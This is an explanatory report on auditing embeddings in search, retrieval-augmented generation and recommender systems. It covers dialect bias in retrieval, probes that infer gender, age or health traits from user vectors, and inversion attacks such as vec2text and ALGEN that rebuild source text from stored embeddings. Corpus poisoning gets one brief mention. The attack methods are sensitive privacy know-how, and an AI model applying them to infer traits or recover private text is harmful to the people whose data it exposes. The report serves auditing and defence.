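# Auditing what retrieval and recommendation embeddings encode about users and content

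## How embeddings rank documents and represent users

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a text, a product or a person so that similar things get similar numbers. Search engines use embeddings to find pages, recommender systems use them to pick posts, films and products, and many chatbots use them to look up documents before answering. The software compares vectors and returns the items with the closest ones. An audit of such a system examines what the vectors encode about people and content, and whether anything besides relevance affects the ranking.

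### From text to vector

An embedding model, also called an encoder, is the neural network that produces embeddings. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the usual steps. The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, then compute a vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding tokens. Finally, pooling combines the token vectors into one, often by averaging them. A three-word query and a long passage therefore both produce vectors of the same length.

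Pooling can also mean keeping one position's vector and dropping the rest. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's open Qwen3 encoders, which append an end-of-text marker to the input and keep only the last layer's vector at that marker. Each position in these models draws on everything before it, so the final one can summarise the whole input. The vector has 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096 numbers, depending on model size. Operators can also put a written instruction before the query, but not before the documents. An auditor who leaves out an instruction the operator uses is testing slightly different query vectors from the ones in use.

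What an encoder treats as similar comes from its training. Developers give it queries, each with a relevant document and a number of irrelevant ones. For a query q and its relevant document d⁺, Zhang and colleagues minimise, leaving out some refinements,

loss = −log( e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Z )

where s is the similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant that controls how sharply the model separates near from far, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over the relevant document and all the irrelevant ones. The loss falls as the relevant document moves towards the query and the others move away. The formula has no term for dialect, gender or politics, either to put them in or to keep them out. If a writer's dialect happens to help match questions to answers in the training pairs, training will tend to preserve it.

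Such traits can also enter embeddings through the language model an encoder is built from. According to *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), early dense retrievers (search components that rank documents by the closeness of embeddings) used purpose-built pairs of encoders, while recent ones reuse generative language models. A recent encoder therefore starts with whatever its parent model learned about how different people write.

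### Ranking and search

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The dot product q · d multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Pan, Wang and Li (2023) point out in *Survey of Vector Database Management Systems* that the dot product alone gives two identical long vectors a higher similarity than two identical short ones. Dividing by the lengths corrects this. If the operator scales all vectors to length 1, the dot product equals the score.

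Top-k search returns the k documents with the highest scores, say the best ten. Everything below the cut is invisible to whoever asked.

The documents a retriever searches are its corpus, and a vector database holds their embeddings along with the source text and metadata such as dates or access rights. Because encoders limit input length, operators usually split long documents into chunks and embed each chunk separately. Comparing a query with every stored vector would be too slow for millions of chunks, so the database builds an index and checks only a promising subset. One common index links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows those links; another sorts the vectors into clusters and searches the nearest few. This approximate search occasionally misses a document that belongs in the top k. An auditor who holds the vectors can also run the slow, exact search to see whether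 the index or the embedding caused the miss.

Some omissions occur because embeddings have a limited number of coordinates. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show that this number limits how many different sets of k documents can be returned across all possible queries. They built a set of very simple queries to test that limit, and state-of-the-art encoders failed on it.

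In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents that a retriever fetches. The system embeds the user's question, takes the top k chunks from the database and adds their text to the language model's prompt. Some systems match on a small chunk and then pass along the larger section around it. Many add a reranker between retrieval and generation, a slower model that reads the query and one candidate together. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the document fits the query, and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A reranker can reorder the retrieved candidates but can't add a document that the embedding search left out.

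### Vectors for people

Recommender systems work in much the same way, with a user in place of the query. A user embedding is a vector that summarises someone's past behaviour, and there are two common ways to build one.

The older method starts with a table of ratings that has a row for each user and a column for each item. MovieLens-1M, a standard research dataset, has 1,000,209 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, so fewer than one cell in twenty is filled. Matrix factorisation fits a short vector p for each user and a short vector q for each item so that p · q is close to the known ratings. The same product then gives a score for each empty cell. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examines systems in which the chance of recommending an item increases with e^(β p·q), and a larger β makes the choice less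 random.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues built user embeddings from shopping data in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026). They took 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers, split each consumer's history into six-month windows, and counted the purchases in each of 1,864 product categories. They then damped large counts and gave more weight to distinctive categories. Finally, they compressed each window's counts to 128 numbers with truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

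For film ratings, Kozaczuk and colleagues used the newer method, which accounts for the order of items. A sequence model processes a person's history item by item and learns to predict the next item, or one that the researchers have withheld. At each layer, it computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each position in the history. The team averaged the final layer's hidden states to get a user embedding of 256 numbers.

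Neither procedure takes a user's age or illnesses as input. But purchases and viewing habits correlate with such traits, so a vector that predicts the next purchase well may encode a good deal of information about them.

Production systems often use separate encoders to map items and users into one vector space. In the setup Google Cloud documents, the operator computes all item vectors in advance, stores them in an index, and computes the query vector live. Retrieval is only an early stage, and later stages can reduce or amplify a skew in the embeddings. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that X's "For You" feed gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, then scores, filters and mixes them.

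### A two-coordinate example

A hypothetical encoder has two coordinates, one for topic and one for dialect. It maps a patient's health question to (0.96, 0.28). Document A is on the same topic in the same dialect, so it has the same vector. Document B is on the same topic in another dialect, at (0.96, −0.28). Document C is less relevant to the question but strongly marked by the patient's dialect, at (0.80, 0.60). All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product. The question's cosine similarity with B is 0.96 × 0.96 − 0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 0.84.

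| Document | Query (0.96, 0.28) | Same question, other dialect (0.96, −0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.96, 0.28) | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| B (0.96, −0.28) | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| C (0.80, 0.60) | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Flipping the second coordinate of the query swaps the ranks of A and B, although the patient is asking about the same thing. The ranking of document C is a more serious problem. For the first patient, C ranks above B purely because of how C is written, even though B is more on topic. If the system returns two documents, the patient won't see B.

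In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) rewrote health questions with features of African American Language while keeping the content fixed. All five dense retrievers they tested ranked the doctor's answer lower on average for the rewritten questions.

Real embeddings are harder to read than the toy one because no coordinate is labeled "dialect". Dialect is more likely to be encoded as a direction that spans hundreds of coordinates and overlaps with other directions. Researchers call this superposition, and they use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the overlapping directions.

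Two measures of ranking quality recur in the experiments. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over queries of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct document. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) adds up the relevance of the returned documents, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.0. NDCG@10 covers only the first ten results. If A is the only correct answer in the example, flipping the dialect moves it from first place to second, which cuts the reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5 and the NDCG, with the standard logarithmic discount, from 1 to 0.63.

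### What an audit can ask

An auditor can ask what someone who obtains the database could learn from its vectors. That person might infer a sensitive attribute (a trait such as gender, health or political leaning whose use or disclosure can harm a person) or recover the original text. This risk would matter even if the ranking were flawless. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that their own method for naming the contents of user embeddings makes it easier to infer things like a recent life event.

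People often confuse whether a trait can be read from an embedding with whether it affects the ranking. Suppose every document in the toy corpus had a zero in the dialect coordinate. The patient's dialect could still be read from the query vector, but it would add nothing to any dot product and so could not change the order of the documents. An auditor therefore has to show separately that a trait affects the results.

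Someone can manipulate the ranking by adding documents built to surface for chosen queries, which is known as corpus poisoning, or by tampering with the encoder itself. Ordinary users of recommender systems also have some power to change rankings. Sharma and colleagues measure how far a person can change their own recommendations by rating differently, and how far a stranger's ratings can change them. For the matrix factorisation system, the stranger's influence was mostly close to 0 or close to 1, so a stranger could usually change a given user's recommendations either very little or almost completely.

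### What the auditor can get hold of

How many of these questions an auditor can answer depends on access. Writers on AI audits distinguish black-, grey- and white-box access, but definitions of grey-box vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts input embeddings and hidden activations as grey-box, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to a company that runs someone else's model and holds the logs and the RAG store but not the weights. For embeddings, it is simpler to ask whether the auditor has the model's weights, the vectors, or only outputs.

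An auditor who can see only outputs sends queries or sets up test accounts and compares the results. This is enough to catch a dialect gap like the one in the example and to answer some of the manipulation questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated a stranger's influence just by varying inputs and watching the recommendations, and reached the same answer as with full access. But the auditor can't tell from outputs why the system returned a particular result, or what a thief could learn from the stored vectors.

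An auditor with access to the vectors can train a probe (a small classifier that predicts an attribute from an embedding), try to reconstruct the original text, or split the vectors into nameable parts. Commercial embedding services sell roughly this level of access to any customer, since they return vectors but keep the model's weights private. Stored vectors alone are less useful than access to a running encoder, which lets the auditor embed new test sentences.

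With access to a model's weights, an auditor can trace a score back through the network, change its internals and observe the effect, and look for hidden behaviour that ordinary queries would never trigger.

An audit can gain more from extra queries than from access to a model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained simulated auditors on well over a thousand small classifiers. When the task was to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditing models, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

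A second task was to detect a company that answers the auditor with the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only final predictions stayed at an AUC of about 0.50, however many queries they made. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) The classifiers took five inputs each and are much simpler than a production retriever, so the sizes of these effects probably won't carry over. Still, an outside auditor can expose an unequal ranking by making many queries, but more queries may not help if the operator substitutes the responses.

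Published source code is hard to place on this scale. Bekavac and Mayer examined X's 2025 code release, about 615,000 lines, and found 13 points where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings that the release omits. These omitted parts contain most of what decides filtering and ranking. xAI's *x algorithm* (2026) documents a later release that adds a pre-trained model and a script that runs retrieval and ranking from end to end. This gives outsiders vectors to study, but they still can't confirm that X runs the published version for its users.

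In the European Union, vetted researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists "data used to personalise recommendations" as an example of such data. The list doesn't mention embeddings, but a stored user embedding fits that description.

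## Recovering personal attributes from embeddings with trained classifiers

Anyone who holds user embeddings can check whether they reveal gender or age, even though the embeddings have no column for either. They can train a probe (a small classifier) to predict the trait from some people's vectors, then test it on other people's. Auditors do this to find leaks, and security researchers call it attribute inference when attackers do it to exploit them.

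### Training and testing a probe

The first step is to collect embeddings of people whose trait is already known, perhaps from a survey or from profile fields that some users filled in. Embeddings may not be hard to obtain. Beková and Alves (*Encoded but Exposed*, 2026) note that companies frequently share user and item embeddings with outside service providers.

For text embeddings, an attacker who can run the same encoder doesn't need leaked labels, because they can embed public texts whose labels are known. For example, Beková and Alves embedded the titles of 1,000 films and compared them with embeddings of the films' plot descriptions. With one small encoder, the correct title had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.91, so it usually ranked first.

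The second step is to split the data into training and test sets by person, so that all of a person's vectors fall in the same set. People often have several vectors, such as one for each comment they wrote or one for each six-month window of shopping. If a person's vectors fall in both sets, the probe can learn that person's distinctive habits and repeat the label that came with them, in which case the score partly measures how recognisable individuals are.

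*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) uses a probe to predict an author's age from a language model's recurrent state, the running memory that some models carry from one token to the next. The experiment used 300 authors from a synthetic corpus. For authors held out of training, the probe's average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age.

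In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used embeddings of more than a million Reddit comments. Their simple classifiers beat always guessing the most common class by 0.25 for gender and 0.24 for being under 25, measured in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. But they don't mention separating training and test data by author, so some of the gain may come from the classifiers recognising prolific commenters. They also ran the final test on the forums and traits that had looked most promising in earlier rounds, which raises the averages.

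The third step is to train the probe. The simplest choice is logistic regression, a linear probe:

P(trait | e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

Here e is the embedding, and training finds the weights w and the offset b. In the toy encoder with one coordinate for topic and one for dialect, the weights (0, 1) would separate the two dialects perfectly. Non-linear probes, such as small neural networks or sets of decision trees, can also use combinations of coordinates that no weighted sum captures.

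The last step is to score the classifier on the held-out people, and plain accuracy is a poor metric. In the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M, 4,331 of the 6,040 users are men, so answering "male" every time is 72% accurate. The same answer scores only 0.5 on both AUC and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class.

### Gender, age and country in user embeddings

The best evidence on recommender systems comes from research on "attribute unlearning", which tries to remove users' traits from their embeddings after training. To test a removal method, researchers first measure how well an attack can infer those traits from the original embeddings, which shows how much ordinary systems leak.

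*Making Users Indistinguishable* (Li, Zhang et al., 2023) trained two recommenders on film ratings and music listening, without giving them anyone's gender. It then assumed that an attacker had the user embeddings and gender labels for a random 10% of users. The attacker trained a classifier on that 10% and used it to predict everyone else's gender. AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.75 across three datasets, two recommenders and two kinds of classifier. The smallest dataset has 943 users, so about 94 labelled users were enough to get an AUC above 0.6.

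In *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker more help by training it on 80% of users and testing it on the other 20%, rotating the split five times. They also added traits with more than two values. The table shows balanced accuracy for a small neural probe on the original embeddings, which had only 32 numbers each. LightGCN is a recommender that passes information along the links between users and the items they chose.

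| Trait | Data | Neural matrix factorisation | LightGCN | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | MovieLens-100K (films) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Gender | MovieLens-1M (films) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gender | LFM-2B (music) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Age, three bands | MovieLens-100K | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Age, three bands | MovieLens-1M | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Country, eight groups | LFM-2B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

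Newer tests support the gender results. In *LEGO*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked three recommenders and inferred gender with balanced accuracies of 0.71 to 0.76 on MovieLens-1M and 0.63 to 0.66 on MovieLens-100K. However, the three papers share authors and datasets, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

These leaks are moderate, and it's hard to say how production systems compare, because none of these experiments tested one. Production systems draw on far more behaviour than a few hundred film ratings, which should make traits easier to infer.

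Deleting data doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues point out that retraining a recommender from scratch can't remove gender, because gender was never in the training data.

Some of this information also reaches the recommendations themselves. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, predicted gender, age, occupation and location from lists of 50 recommended items. They found a weak but consistent signal, even when the recommender had not used those attributes. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports an accuracy of up to 0.76 for gender on MovieLens-1M. This is plain accuracy, and always predicting "male" would score about 0.72, so the result is not directly comparable to the similar figures for embeddings.

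### Controls for text embeddings

Chance is a fair baseline for matrix factorisation. Before training, the model assigns each user random numbers, so a probe trained on those numbers should score about 0.5. Any score above that after training comes from the user's behaviour.

Text encoders are harder to judge because even an untrained one turns "she" and "he" into different vectors. A probe can use that difference to predict gender even if the encoder has learned nothing about it. Researchers therefore run the same probe on a copy of the encoder with random weights and compare the scores.

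In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained classifiers to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Accuracy was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with a copy whose weights above the word-level layer were random. On accuracy alone, training those layers seems to have added very little.

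An alternative, minimum-description-length (MDL) probing, also measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has everyone's vectors and labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K classes and Bob knows nothing else, each label takes log₂K bits, or one bit for a trait with two values.

In the "online" version of the method, Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels at that price. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on, with blocks that roughly double in size. The total length is

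L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their vectors)

where pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the first i blocks. Dividing the cost without a probe, n log₂K for n labels, by L gives the compression. When a trait is easy to find in the vectors, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the code is short.

Voita and Titov tested minimum description length (MDL) on a control task in which they gave each word a random tag. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the random tags and only 93.7% on the real parts of speech, because it could memorise which tag went with which word. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The gap between the trained model and its partly random copy was also wider under MDL than under accuracy, with 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the copy.

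Even with a random-weight baseline, it is unclear whether the embedding holds more information than the individual words. In the clinical summaries that *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examines, a classifier using only word frequencies predicted demographic group better than chance, even though most of the summarisation methods rarely mentioned race explicitly. The likely clues include medications, other illnesses and social history.

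Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by giving the probe the word-level features as well. If B is the vector of word-level features and e is the embedding, the quantity of interest is

Perf([B; e]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's score, the brackets join two vectors end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros in place of the embedding. The difference is what the embedding adds to the words.

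Probing B and e separately and subtracting the scores can undervalue an embedding. One that held only what the words leave out could score below the words alone and look worthless. Hewitt and colleagues found a mild form of this in ELMo. With plain subtraction, the part-of-speech information beyond the word level fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, half as much.

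For privacy, the classifier's raw score on held-out people matters most. If a thief can infer a patient's race from a stolen vector, the patient is exposed even if word counts would have revealed it too. Controls such as a word-count baseline help locate the source of the leak. If word counts explain all of it, switching to another encoder probably won't help much.

### Gender in text encoders

Earlier work on bias in embeddings mostly compared words. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) measured whether nine models placed job titles closer to "woman" or to "man". Nurse and homemaker tended towards the female words and CEO towards the male ones, but the models disagreed about many jobs, and in Meta's Llama 2, every job on the list was closer to the female words. This kind of test measures stereotypes, but it doesn't show whether someone could infer a particular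 person's gender from a stored vector.

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) ran minimum description length (MDL) probes on every layer of several encoders, using 396,347 biographies labelled with each subject's gender. They used a random-weight copy of each model as the control. Most of the encoders were general-purpose models such as BERT and RoBERTa, but they also included Jina Embeddings, which is popular in retrieval-augmented generation.

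Gender compression was highest in the last layer of every model, which is the layer encoders commonly use to build a document's embedding. It was about 23 for both sizes of BERT. (The paper's printed formula for compression is inverted, but the discussion makes clear that higher values mean more gender information.) At a compression of 23, encoding a gender label takes about 0.04 bits on average with the vector, compared with one bit without it. RoBERTa's compression was lower than BERT's.

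In the earlier layers, by contrast, the gender signal weakened from one layer to the next, and at one layer near the end the random-weight copies had higher compression than the trained models. An auditor who probed only that layer would have reached the wrong conclusion about the vectors a retriever stores.

Fine-tuning also affects probing results. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to predict people's occupations, gender compression fell sharply, often below the random baseline. Fine-tuning for search may have a different effect, so the version to probe is the one the operator runs.

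The main weakness of the study is that biographies usually refer to their subject as "he" or "she". Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared the encoders against random weights, not word-level features, so the result may mostly show that encoders preserve pronouns well. Preserving pronouns still leaks gender if the database holds CVs or medical notes. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a search query without pronouns reveals who typed it. Tests on queries have to look for subtler signs, such as dialect or political leaning.

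### What a failed probe shows

A score of 0.5 shows that one type of probe, trained on a certain number of people, couldn't read the trait. It doesn't show that the trait is absent. Hewitt and colleagues use encryption to make the point: an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the original, but a simple classifier can't get at it. In their framework, the information in an embedding is always relative to a family of probes V. The uncertainty that remains about a trait Y, given an embedding R, is

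H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[R](Y)]

or the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach. A larger family can only lower it.

Auditors compare linear and non-linear probes because a linear probe can miss a trait that the embedding encodes. Suppose people with a trait sit at both ends of one coordinate and everyone else sits in the middle. No weighted sum separates the two groups, but a decision tree can separate them with two cuts. If a linear probe does as well as a non-linear one, the trait probably lies along a single direction. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the trait is encoded non-linearly, and an attacker can still use it.

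Even two non-linear probes can disagree completely. Li and colleagues tested a removal method that pulled the embeddings of users of different genders towards each other. Afterwards, their neural probe scored an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52, close to chance, which suggested that the removal had worked. But boosted decision trees scored 0.97 or more on the same vectors, compared with 0.64–0.73 before the removal. The method had compressed each gender into a very narrow cluster, and the two clusters were close together but still distinct, so the trees could separate them. An auditor who had run only the neural probe would have approved embeddings from which gender could be recovered almost perfectly.

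A classifier's failure to recover an attribute from one set of embeddings is also weak evidence that it will fail on another. Data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou includes an anonymised user trait called Feat1, which has seven values. Chen and colleagues predicted it from LightGCN embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for guessing. Yu and colleagues, also using LightGCN, got 0.13. Differences in data preparation or training might explain the gap, but either result alone would have been misleading.

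A more basic problem with rare traits is that few people in the sample have them. If 2% of people have a trait and the auditor has labels for 1,000 people, only about 20 will have it, and a test set made up of one-fifth of the sample will include about four of them. An AUC based on four positive cases means very little, so a report of a failed probe should at least give the number of positive cases and the types of probe tried.

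### When the trait is rare

Results from successful probes also need careful interpretation. On a platform with a million users, 2% of whom have a sensitive trait, a probe that flags 80% of the users who have it and 10% of those who don't would flag 16,000 users correctly and 98,000 wrongly. Only about 14% of the flagged users would have the trait.

| | Has the trait | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
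| Flagged | 16,000 | 98,000 | 114,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 882,000 | 886,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged people have the trait, even though the probe is strong. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85, compared with at most 0.76 for the gender attacks on the original recommender embeddings. A probe that was right about 76% of people in each group would flag around 250,000 users, and just 6% of them would have the trait. AUC and balanced accuracy don't show how few flagged users have the trait, because neither metric depends on how common the trait is.

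The leak is harmful even though most of the flags are wrong. One person in 50 in the population has the trait, compared with one in seven on the list the probe produces. That is good enough for a scammer or an advertiser, who loses little by contacting the wrong person, and it gives anyone who wants certainty a much shorter list to investigate. The 16,000 people correctly flagged have lost control over who learns of a trait they may have told nobody about.

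The other 98,000 face a different harm. An insurer might quote them a higher price for an illness they don't have, or an employer might reject their application. They're unlikely to find out why, so they can't correct the mistake.

EU data-protection law can cover both groups. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal certain traits, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender and age are not on the list, though they are still personal data. In case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers data that reveal such a trait only indirectly. The case concerned publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner online, from which readers could deduce the person's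 sexual orientation. In C-252/21, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In C-21/23, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else. None of these judgments is about embeddings, and they don't settle whether a stored vector falls under Article 9 before anyone has run a probe on it.

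## Reconstructing the original text from stored embeddings

A probe can only find a trait that the auditor thought to look for. With embedding inversion, the auditor tries to recover the source text itself, including any names, dates and complaints. This matters most to organisations that delete documents and keep only the vectors, perhaps to comply with rules on data minimisation. If someone can turn the vectors back into text, those organisations still hold much of what they deleted.

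Researchers score reconstructions in several ways. Exact match is the share of texts recovered word for word. Token F1 rises with correct words, in any order, and falls with wrong ones. BLEU counts short word sequences that the original and the reconstruction share, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. All scores here run from 0 to 100.

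### Guess, re-embed, correct

The attacker has a vector e and wants the text whose embedding comes closest to it:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

where φ is the encoder. Trying every possible text would take forever. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, narrowed the search with two trained models, in a method called vec2text. The first model learns from millions of texts and their vectors to produce a rough guess from a vector alone. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target. The second model takes the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and produces a corrected text. The attacker then embeds that text and repeats the process.

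In one run, the target was a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. By the fourth guess, the text matched the target exactly, including his birth date (25 August 1954) and birthplace (Ebingen).

An attacker using Vec2text must be able to query the encoder, both to make training pairs and to check each guess, but doesn't need its weights. Any customer of a commercial embedding service can make these queries. The attacker can also tell when the attack has worked, because a cosine similarity of 1 between the guess's embedding and the stored one almost certainly means that the guess is the original text.

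Morris and colleagues tested the method on 32-token passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder. The first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates kept at each round, 92% of the reconstructions were exact. Most of the gain came from re-embedding each guess. In a simpler version that kept one candidate, 52% were exact after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% when the model corrected its guesses without using their embeddings.

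The team also tested clinical notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which earlier researchers had inserted fake patient names. Vec2text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. With OpenAI's older encoder, text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery fell from 61% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8% for texts of about 81, although token F1 for the longer texts was still 84.

### Attacks that need less preparation

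Vec2text needs new models for each encoder, and training the slowest one took two days on four GPUs. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that avoids this per-encoder training. It uses an ordinary language model to propose likely next words and keeps the partial sentences whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. The first pass starts from the prompt "tell me a story", and later passes ask for sentences similar to the best result so far. A correction model, trained once on reconstructions from a single encoder, then turns the candidates into a final text. It also improved results on three other encoders. The attacker still has to query the target encoder. Inverting a web passage took 90 seconds on one GPU.

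The reconstructions are less accurate than those of vec2text, with token F1 between 50 and 60 on 32-token passages. To test whether they could still do harm, the team inverted embeddings of emails from the public Enron corpus and had GPT-4 compare each reconstruction with the original. GPT-4 judged that the reconstruction leaked some information about the email in 82% to 92% of cases, depending on the encoder. The encoder with the highest leakage rate had a token F1 of only 21.6. One of its reconstructions was garbled but still showed that the email congratulated someone on a promotion to "MD".

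A reconstruction that got only the email's topic right would still count as revealing "any information." The test also lacked a control in which GPT-4 compared emails with reconstructions of other emails, so it's unclear how often it would answer yes for mismatched pairs. The Enron result is good evidence that embeddings reveal an email's topic, but weaker evidence that they reveal confidential details.

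Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, considered an attacker who has only a few leaked texts together with their vectors. The attacker first trains a text generator on public text, using an encoder of their own. They then look for a matrix W that converts the victim's vectors into their own encoder's format, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

where vᵢ is the leaked vector of text i and aᵢ is the attacker's own vector for the same text. This is ordinary least squares, which takes one calculation. Finally, the attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and feeds the result to the generator.

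With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 on six encoders, two of them OpenAI's. Vec2text scored at most about 17 when trained on the same number of pairs. The paper also claims partial success from a single pair, but the evidence is weak, since the score was about 10 and random vectors scored 7. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20. Even with 1,000 pairs, ALGEN recovered names and other specifics poorly, with an F1 of 20 to 24 for named entities.

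A later method, Zero2Text, combines the two ideas. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a language model proposes sentences while the attacker keeps refining a linear map between the two encoders, so the attack needs no leaked pairs or advance training.

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the stolen vectors | Preparation for each new encoder |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Queries to the encoder | Millions of embedded texts, two trained models |
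| ZSinvert | Queries to the encoder | None |
| ALGEN | Up to about 1,000 texts with their vectors | One least-squares fit |
| Zero2Text | Queries to the encoder | None in advance |

Every reconstruction attack that *Embedding Inference Attack* compares needs either access to the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and their embeddings. Keeping the encoder private therefore gives an operator some protection, but ALGEN's results suggest that a small leak of such pairs would remove much of it.

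### Tests on commercial encoders

Most of this work used older open encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and ran it on GTR-base for comparison. They trained the attack for each encoder on about 8.8 million web passages and tested it on five types of text, with 800 samples of each, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The attack ran for at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate per round.

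The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and stray whitespace. The figure in brackets is BERTScore F1, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in context.

| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 (97.9) | 31.6 (96.2) | 14.8 (93.7) |
| General instructions | 24.5 (95.1) | 18.5 (93.7) | 11.1 (92.5) |
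| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 (91.5) | 12.6 (88.7) | 8.1 (91.1) |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 (90.7) | 9.9 (89.0) | 9.0 (87.4) |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 (67.7) | 7.0 (47.1) | 6.0 (60.9) |

OpenAI's encoder had the highest exact-match rate for every type of text. It also has the longest vectors (1,536 numbers, against 1,024 for Mistral's and 768 for GTR-base), but the encoders differ in too many other ways to tell from this study whether length is the reason.

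The health-related result is less alarming than it sounds, because the texts are prompts that people might type into a chatbot, not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes selected them with keywords such as "symptom" and "doctor". Many may follow stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of...", which would make them easier to reconstruct.

Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or sensitive attributes, so the 47.4% is not the rate at which private facts leak. BERTScore doesn't measure this either, because a reconstruction can score well and still lose a detail. In one of their illustrations, the attack reconstructed a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults from its OpenAI embedding as a question about the disease's symptoms and treatment. The reconstruction reveals the topic, but not that the question concerned adults.

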